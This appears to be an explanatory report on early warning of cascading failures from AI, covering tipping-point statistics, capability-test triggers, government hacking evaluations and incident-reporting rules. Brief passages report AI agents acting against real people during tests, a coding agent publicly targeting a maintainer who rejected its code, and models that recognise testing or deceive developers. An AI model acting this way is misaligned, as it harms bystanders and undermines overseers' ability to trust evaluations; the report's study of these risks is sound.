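Cascading failures are hard to forecast partly because people, unlike storms, change their behavior in response to forecasts. In 2002 the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin gave the name "endogenous risk" to risk that the participants in a system create by reacting to each other. For example, bankers may respond to a long calm by borrowing more. Standard risk measures, which rely on recent price swings, then show low risk while the danger is growing.

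Something similar could happen with AI in the invented city. If the hospital's software works perfectly for three years, managers may cut the training that lets nurses sort patients by hand. A software failure would then do more harm than before, even though the recorded failure rate would be at its lowest.

A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If a regulator warns that a model is about to fail and every hospital using it switches to a backup, the hospitals avoid disruption and the warning looks mistaken. A warning that a bank is in trouble can cause the bank to fail, because frightened customers withdraw their money.

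Measurements of risk can also become less reliable when regulators act on them. According to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose a regulator limits the share of essential services that may run on one AI model. Companies might sign contracts with a second supplier they never use, or buy from one whose model makes the same mistakes. The indicator would improve even though the services could still fail together.

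### Signs of an approaching collapse

The most developed argument for early warning is about systems with a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change feeds on itself and moves the system into a different state. Shallow lakes are the usual example. Fertiliser can wash into a lake for years with little visible effect, until the plants that keep the water clear die off and algae take over. Reducing the fertiliser to its earlier level may not bring the clear water back.

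Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in a 2009 review (reprinted in co-author Vasilis Dakos's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected*) that systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly from small shocks, an effect called critical slowing down. They compared a system to a ball in a valley. In a steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As the tipping point approaches, the valley becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return.

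A simple equation shows why it can be measurable:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the system's distance from its normal state at time t, a is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later, and the noise consists of small random shocks. When a is 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears in one step. When a is 0.95, losing half takes about 14 steps, so new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. If the noise has variance σ², the variance V of x settles where V = a²V + σ², which gives

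V = σ²/(1 − a²)

The variance is 1.3 times that of the noise when a is 0.5 and 10.3 times when a is 0.95. As a rises, each value of x also resembles the one before it more closely. This resemblance is called autocorrelation, and in this equation it equals a.

The variance grows without limit as a approaches 1, just as the expected size of a cascade does as R approaches 1. Being close to a threshold makes the size of a cascade hard to forecast, but in some systems it may also make the danger detectable. For instance, the hospital might notice that its queues took 20 minutes to recover from a brief software fault in January but two hours to recover from a similar one in June.

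Experiments on lasers, nerve cells and a whole lake ecosystem have confirmed that slowing down occurs. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), ecologists gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The 2009 review also describes rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt shifts in the ancient climate, and rising variance minutes before some epileptic seizures. Lakes can also "flicker" between two states before settling in the new one. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes lake sediments that recorded such flickering years before the water turned permanently cloudy.

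### Where the signs fail

Critical slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its threshold slowly. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, looked for this slowing before seven crashes in a market where traders bet on the price of bitcoin with borrowed money. When a trader's losses reach a limit, the exchange automatically closes their position, which pushes the price further in the same direction and closes more positions. On 10 October 2025, this process closed more than $19 billion of positions in a few hours.

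Garcia Seuma tested each of seven crashes with 39 combinations of settings, because a signal that appears under only one combination may be a fluke. Autocorrelation in the price rose under most combinations before five of the crashes, but not before the other two, including the October 2025 crash, which followed sudden news about tariffs. Data from the October crash alone suggested that warning signs appear in borrowing and orders rather than in the price, but an earlier crash showed almost the reverse pattern. With so few cases, Garcia Seuma treats the division between slow and sudden crashes as a hypothesis.

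Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues found no critical slowing down before major stock market crashes in the US, Germany and the UK, although variance did rise (*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, 2016). Over 115 years, the Dow Jones index produced 16 strong variance signals, of which nine came before a crash or a lesser crisis and seven were false alarms. That is a fairly good record, but the interval between signal and crash ranged from three months to five years. Guttal and colleagues suggest that increasingly strong shocks caused these crashes, even though the market was not close to a tipping point. Markets are also hard to forecast because traders who discover a predictable pattern make money from it until it disappears, as Dakos and colleagues noted in a 2009 review.

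Cascades can shorten the warning even where slowing down does occur. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that drives a faster one. If the faster system tips while the slow one is tipping, the warning typically lasts only about as long as the slow system's collapse, however gradually the original pressure built up. A society might adopt AI over ten years and still have only days of warning before a dependent service failed.

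Some of the apparent successes may also be illusions, because researchers often test warning signs on historical cases selected for having ended in collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a mistake in criminal trials. A prosecutor shows that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence. The jury wrongly concludes that the defendant is very unlikely to be innocent, even though several innocent people in a large city may match.

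Boettiger and Hastings tested the effect by simulating an animal population under conditions that never got worse, so there was no approaching tipping point to detect. The population collapsed by chance in 266 runs, and many of those runs showed rising variance or autocorrelation just before the collapse. A population goes extinct by chance only after a series of losses close together, which looks much like slow recovery. Finding these signs before known collapses therefore does not show that they can predict one. The predator experiment is better evidence because the ecologists chose both lakes in advance, although they altered only one.

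### Machine-learned warnings

Machine learning might find patterns that simple measures of variance miss, but a fair test has to include systems that did not tip. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test, using long records of plankton from nine lakes. Most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of indicators combined data on several kinds of plankton and classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but the margins of error included 50%. Many abrupt changes in the lakes did not look like true tipping points, so in theory there was no reason to expect a warning before them.

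O'Brien and colleagues also tested EWSNet, a machine-learning model built to recognise approaching tipping points. In monthly data, it detected 92% of tipping points but correctly classified only 20% of the cases without one. A version with differently scaled training data detected 12% and correctly classified 77% of the other cases. EWSNet's developers recommend adjusting it to each system, but O'Brien and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to know whether it worked in general. Adjusting it requires realistic examples, which are scarce for a kind of collapse that has never happened.

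Researchers are still developing these methods. *Echoes Before Collapse* (2025) applies deep learning to flickering, while *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) relies on one simple statistic. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) focuses on measuring the skill of such warnings. Measuring skill is probably more urgent, since the lake results suggest that a detector can look excellent when its false alarms aren't counted.

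### Are the largest events more predictable?

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some of the largest disasters are easier to foresee than ordinary ones. The opposing view is associated with Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme events that people explain only in hindsight. *Prediction* (2010) summarises this view as the claim that, if all events follow one power law, a great earthquake starts out the same as a small one and just keeps growing.

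Sornette's *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) argues that some extreme events are too large to fit the power law that describes smaller ones. It attributes these "dragon-kings" to special mechanisms, such as growth that feeds on itself, which observers might detect in advance. The paper reports examples from six kinds of data, including financial losses, earthquakes and epileptic seizures. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says the same approach enabled his research group to warn of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese share prices.

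Two successful warnings are hard to judge without knowing how many other warnings the group issued and how many crashes it missed, which is the selection problem Boettiger and Hastings identified. Guttal and colleagues' results are also evidence against the idea that market crashes are tipping points, although the rise in variance fits the broader claim that strain builds up before a crash.

According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, cascades of all sizes belong to one continuous distribution when R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is below 1. When R is above 1, cascades split into two groups, one that dies out early and one that takes down much of the system. Evidence that R had risen above 1 would be a valuable warning that very large cascades had become possible, but it wouldn't identify which small failure would start one.

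### The dispute over VPIN

After the flash crash of 2010, some economists thought that they had found an indicator that would have given hours of warning. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, reported that their measure, VPIN, had captured a growing danger in the hours and days before the crash. VPIN stands for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading" and measures how one-sided trading is. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume, estimates how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers, and averages the imbalance:

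VPIN = average of |buy volume − sell volume| / block volume

In theory, firms that normally offer both to buy and to sell become nervous when almost all orders are on one side, because other traders may know something they don't. If these firms withdraw, prices can collapse.

Andersen and Bondarenko disputed the finding in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. By their calculations, VPIN reached its record after the crash rather than before it. Their *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013) added that an hour before the crash, one version of VPIN was at a level it had exceeded on 71 earlier days (12% of the sample), and another was at a level it had exceeded on 189 (31%).

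Andersen and Bondarenko's more basic objection was that VPIN rises almost automatically when trading is heavy or prices swing widely. Large price swings tend to continue for a while, so any measure of current swings will predict future ones to some extent. After controlling for current volume and volatility, they found that VPIN added no predictive power.

In a reply also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), Easley and colleagues said their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate, and that independent research supported VPIN. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that the supporting studies had confirmed the correlation without controlling for volatility. They also questioned the studies' independence, because López de Prado was affiliated with the laboratory whose researchers ran them. The two sides never agreed on how to sort trades into buying and selling, and the results depend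 on the sorting method.

Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case on whether VPIN adds anything to the figures supervisors already watch, which is the question that matters most to supervisors. Their data also show that a threshold can be misleading. Easley and colleagues gave the example of a rule that would halt trading whenever VPIN entered the top 10% of its past values. Because there are about 50 VPIN readings a day, such a rule could be triggered on more days than the 10% figure suggests. In Andersen and Bondarenko's sample, at least one reading reached that level on 16% of days.

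### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Alarms about rare disasters have the same weakness as the night-time monitor that gave ten false alarms for each true one. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and an alarm sounds before 90% of disasters and in only 5% of quiet years. Over 1,000 years there will be about ten disasters, of which the alarm catches nine. It will also sound in about 50 of the 990 quiet years. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

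(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

Catching every disaster would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, because most of the errors are false alarms in quiet years. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% of quiet years would raise that share to 48%, but this usually requires making the alarm less sensitive, so it misses more disasters. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends measuring this trade-off for each dataset before relying on a signal, and finds that detection can be difficult even when the system behaves as the theory assumes.

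An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still very informative when the estimated chance of disaster is otherwise 1%. The alarm raises that estimate to 15%, and its absence lowers it to about 0.1%. EWSNet's results on monthly lake data imply a far less useful alarm, which would raise a 1% chance only to about 1.1%.

It would take about 1,000 years to observe ten disasters, so analysts can't measure the alarm's accuracy by waiting. They have to test it on simulations, near misses or different systems, and good results in those tests may not carry over.

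### Finding weak points instead

It is often easier to find the weak points in a connected system than to forecast when a cascade will happen. A building inspector who finds a corroded beam can tell the owner to replace it without knowing when the roof will fall. On the enlarged hospital network, anyone with the road map could list the six pairs of closures that would shut every hospital, without knowing whether any of them would ever happen.

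Scheffer and colleagues similarly conclude that their own indicators cannot predict transitions, because a random shock will usually push a system into a transition before it reaches the threshold. They recommend using the indicators to rank situations from fragile to resilient. The 2009 review suggests measuring recovery by deliberately causing small disturbances. The power company could switch off its AI forecasts for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon, with engineers ready to step in, and repeat the test every few months to see whether recovery was slowing.

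When R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the expected size of a cascade. This makes cascades hard to forecast, but it also means that a small reduction in R can make a system much safer. Reducing R from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the expected cascade from 100 failures to ten, whichever part fails first. Engineers can lower R by removing a heavily used dependency, even if they don't know R's exact value.

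Tests for weak points need to cover what organisations have in common. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* concludes that separating agents and making them less alike can change how a fault spreads, but that a minimum level of systemic risk remains unless firms prevent the fault or remove what the agents share. Suppose a city's hospital, bank and power company use AI services from different vendors, all built on the same model. Each could pass a test in which only its own vendor's service went down, with help from organisations that were still working. Only a test that switched off the shared model for all three at once would show whether the city could cope without it.

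## How much warning can tests of AI models give?

Governments can also look for danger in the AI models themselves. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are probably the most developed warning tool for AI. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each limited access to a new model's hacking abilities because of these evaluations. Such tests can give weeks or months of warning that a dangerous ability is coming, but they reveal much less about how a failure would spread from one organisation to another.

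### The original proposal

Developers who train a larger model cannot fully predict what it will be able to do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) worried that training could unintentionally produce skill at hacking, deception or weapons design. The 21 researchers worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

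One proposal is to get early warning from weaker models. Before training a large model, a developer tests earlier and smaller ones and projects how the results will change with size. The developer then repeats the tests on the large model at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, the developer can study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model instead, or pause.

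Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test both what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued harmful goals. A developer can apply this rule without estimating how likely misuse is, which nobody can measure well. The proposal's main weakness as a warning system, which the researchers acknowledged, is that some abilities appear only in larger models, so smaller ones may show no sign of them.

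### How developers set triggers

To turn a test into a warning, a developer first defines a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's network without human help, precisely enough to test for it. The developer then builds tasks that require the ability, from easy to very hard, so that progress is visible before a model can do the hardest ones. Finally, the developer sets a trigger score below the dangerous level and states what it will do when a model reaches that score.

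The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide to this process for companies that must comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a template for companies that follow the Code. A company using the template decides in advance when to run quick tests and when to run full ones, at times the Code calls "trigger points". It compares the results with a series of risk tiers, which are the actual triggers, adds a safety margin, and estimates when its models may reach the next tier.

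METR's example tier for hacking covers models that can carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication by themselves. The template treats the risk at that tier as unacceptable without adequate safety and security measures. Companies can change the wording, so two companies could follow the Code with quite different margins.

Developers can also schedule tests by growth in computing power instead of by the calendar, so that tests come more often when development speeds up. Anthropic's first policy of this kind, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, as well as every three months.

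OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" level for hacking. *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

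Requiring a developer to act when it cannot rule out danger is a kind of safety margin, because uncertainty then counts in favour of caution. But the trigger did not stop OpenAI from releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful hacking and planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

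Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. The changes may have made the rules stricter, but a company that can rewrite its own trigger as a model approaches it could also weaken the trigger.

### How far below the danger level a trigger must be

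Suppose that hacking becomes dangerous when a model can complete tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. Suppose also that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, and that a regulator tests models every six months. Both the danger level and the doubling time are illustrative. Between two tests, the length grows by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

The trigger must therefore be no higher than about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8). If the regulator set it at 20 hours, a model that scored 19 would not reach it, and its successor could reach 54 hours by the next test.

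Even a 14-hour trigger leaves no time to act in the worst case, because a model that scores just under 14 hours at one test would be at 40 by the next. Let T be the time between tests, L the time people need to run the test and respond, and D the doubling time. Then

highest safe trigger = danger level / 2^((T + L)/D)

If the response takes two months, the trigger falls to 10 hours. Testing every two months instead of every six would raise it to 20 hours. A full evaluation also usually takes METR at least one or two weeks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

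The best measurements of the doubling time come from METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Both organisations measure a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. For example, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

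In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, it grows 2.4-fold in six months. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 2.7-fold growth over six months. In a separate study of hacking, Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or 2.1-fold growth (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*).

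These figures are close to one another, but they can change quickly. Three months before its February estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. A six-month safety margin based on that earlier figure would have lasted about three and a half months at the February rate. Two later models exceeded even the February trend. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

The danger level is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody knows whether serious harm becomes possible at 10, 40 or 100 hours, and it depends on how well potential victims defend themselves. If the true level were 10 hours, a trigger set at 10 hours would give no warning.

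### Government tests of hacking ability

Much of the published government testing concerns hacking. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of hacking puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

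Real attacks involve many steps, so AISI also built simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Taking over the whole network in one of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who tests a model only once, before launch, could miss an improvement like this.

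The two ranges were easier than many real targets. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

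Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but released it only to a few major technology companies. The think tank IAPS describes this programme, Project Glasswing, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. Anthropic argued that attackers with access to the model could do unprecedented damage if defenders had not first used it to fix critical software. The restriction was an attempt to give defenders time to act on a test result.

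Some security experts thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, one of them, Bruce Schneier, called the announcement a marketing stunt. If older models could already do most of what Mythos Preview did, keeping the new model from the public would protect very little.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence two months later. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, which mostly measured how well models can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because they used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored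 close to the maximum on several tests.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so organisations may have found more flaws because they searched more. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it made fewer mistakes and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

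The tests of exploitation therefore gave Anthropic good reason for caution, even if the case about finding flaws was weaker. The size of the jump also makes triggers hard to set. With the illustrative doubling time of four months, a model that arrives six months after the last test would be 2.8 times as capable as the last one tested if it were on trend, but 9.5 times as capable (2^(13/4)) if it were seven months ahead. Few developers would accept a trigger low enough to allow for that, because models that posed little danger would constantly set it off.

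### How long a restriction can help

When one company restricts a model, defenders gain time only until attackers can get a similar one elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most here because their developers publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this gap gives advance notice of when an ability will be available without a developer's protections.

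The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tracked the same gap by testing Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading US models. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploitation tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

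But Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The agencies published their results on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A hospital could be alerted within those four days, but it probably could not replace its old software in that time.

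The gap has since stayed about the same. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI found that it performed about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. Defenders who took the June model as a warning had about five months to prepare.

### Tests that are too easy or too limited

A test stops giving warnings once models complete every task in it. The longest task that AISI used to measure time horizons takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 14-hour trigger from the example is close to the limit of what either organisation can measure.

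AISI has been building harder tests, and spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

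AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Building it had taken slightly longer than AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. The test also gave no gradual warning, because results jumped from no successes to success in every run. A range of intermediate difficulty might have shown the ability developing.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release but didn't publish these results until about two weeks after the release, and three months after GPT-6 Astra came out. Early results can still help a developer prepare safeguards, but a power company that relies on published findings has less time to prepare.

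Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. AISI limits each shorter task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, to keep its measurements comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million in the ranges, and expects recent models would do better with more. A failed attempt therefore shows only that a model could not do the task with that budget and those tools. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in normal use.

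Tests can also overstate the danger. AISI switched off the safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the results show what the models can do without protection, not what an ordinary customer can make them do. This is the right way to measure an ability that might leak or be copied, but it overstates the immediate danger from a model whose safeguards work.

Testing can also cause harm, as Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests in 2026 after AI agents took action against real people during one of them, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. During such a pause, a regulator has less warning of what new models can do.

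### Harms that no test of a single model can find

Shevlane and colleagues excluded risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society, because tests of a model reveal less about them. They also left out harm from models that do important jobs badly, for which developers already had tests of accuracy and reliability. These two exclusions cover most of what happens in the invented city, where the shared model could show no hacking ability in any test and still cause the disaster.

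Capability tests are more useful when the shock is an attack. They can show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but the damage depends on how many organisations run such networks and how quickly they fix known flaws. If a hospital installs security updates within a day and a power company takes six months, the same test result implies a much greater risk for the power company.

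## What can incident reports and monitoring of AI in use detect?

Once an AI model is in use, governments can look for danger in public databases of AI incidents, reports that the law requires from companies, and statistics that developers publish about their users. These sources can capture sudden, severe events that someone can trace to an AI system, but they are much worse at capturing near misses, harm that builds up slowly, and failures that start in one organisation and do damage in another. When AI agents attacked outside companies during tests in 2026, the first alarms whose history has been published came from security monitoring and from a developer's search of its old records.

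### Databases that rely on news

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that began in 2020. Anyone can submit a link to a report of harm, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. The database accepts alleged harms as well as proven ones.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news articles for events involving AI and sorts them into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it could have. One entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), includes an AI-generated summary of three flaws that security researchers discovered and Google then patched. The explanation of the entry's label refers to flaws that "were exploited" to extract users'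 data, which could describe either a researcher's demonstration that theft is possible or an actual theft by a criminal.

Both collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. Suppose 10,000 AI incidents happen every year and the share reported in the press rises from 1% to 2%. The number in a database would double from 100 to 200, although nothing had become more dangerous. Reporters are also more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about a bad forecasting program at a small power company. And a count of incidents doesn't include how often people used the software without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

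The yearly total of reported incidents is almost useless as an early-warning indicator, but the databases are still useful for learning what kinds of failure have happened before. For example, a hospital choosing triage software can look for earlier cases of similar software going wrong.

### Reports that the law requires

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market regulator of the country where it happened. The provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity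 breach.

The duty on high-risk systems probably has little practical effect yet. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), the main deadlines for these systems are now December 2027 and, for products under EU safety law, August 2028.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

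All these deadlines start when a company learns of the incident. They can shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but not the time before discovery, which was much longer in some of the 2026 cases.

### A stress test with ten incidents

Would criteria like these pick out the incidents that matter? Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found no earlier work that had checked. They designed their own set of eight criteria, borrowing from rules on disease outbreaks, finance and aviation, and worked through ten cases to see what the criteria would have caught. An assessor applies the criteria in order:

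1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how certain is that?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many do for military uses?
3. Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody take the files that make up a model, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
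5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident falls into one of three groups. "Escalate" means it needs an international response, "alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means it needs no international response.

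| Incident | Result | Deciding factor or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert | Near miss |
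| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate | Severity, once grouped |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use excluded |
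| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about flagged conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |

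The criteria worked most reliably for events like the spying campaign, which were individually severe and clearly linked to AI. The deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified only because the fourth criterion let assessors group many small cases. Even then, the result depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for combining them.

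The school shooting is the most troubling of the discarded cases. The criteria exclude it because AI did not cause the shooting, but if the allegation is true, OpenAI's systems detected a danger before anybody was hurt, as an early-warning system should. A government that adopted these criteria would need another rule for warnings that an AI company holds about its users.

Gomez and colleagues designed the criteria, chose the ten incidents and judged the results themselves, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. Nearly all the cases were already known to be alarming, so the test cannot show how many harmless events the same criteria would escalate. The conclusions about EU and Californian law come from reading the legal texts, since there is no public record of reports to check them against. They are still persuasive, because most follow directly from the wording.

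### Why the laws miss incidents

The EU and Californian definitions mostly require harm to have happened. SB 53, for example, treats the theft of a frontier model's files as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft at once but never learn what the thief did with the model. Gomez and colleagues found one clear exception, an SB 53 clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

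Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez and colleagues argue for the same approach to AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Their third criterion is a short list like the one for diseases. Such a list works for smallpox partly because a laboratory can confirm the disease. "Loss of control" over a model is much harder to confirm, so a rule based on it would need a careful definition to avoid many false alarms.

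Another weakness is that both laws treat incidents one at a time. A single deepfake might rate 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions of them rate 4 or 5. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at financial firms, requires a firm to combine incidents with the same root cause, so several small outages can add up to a major incident that the firm must report.

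Combining incidents by root cause is the closest current rules come to detecting a shared dependency. But under DORA, each firm combines only its own incidents, so the rule would not connect minor faults at a hospital, a bank and a power company that use the same model.

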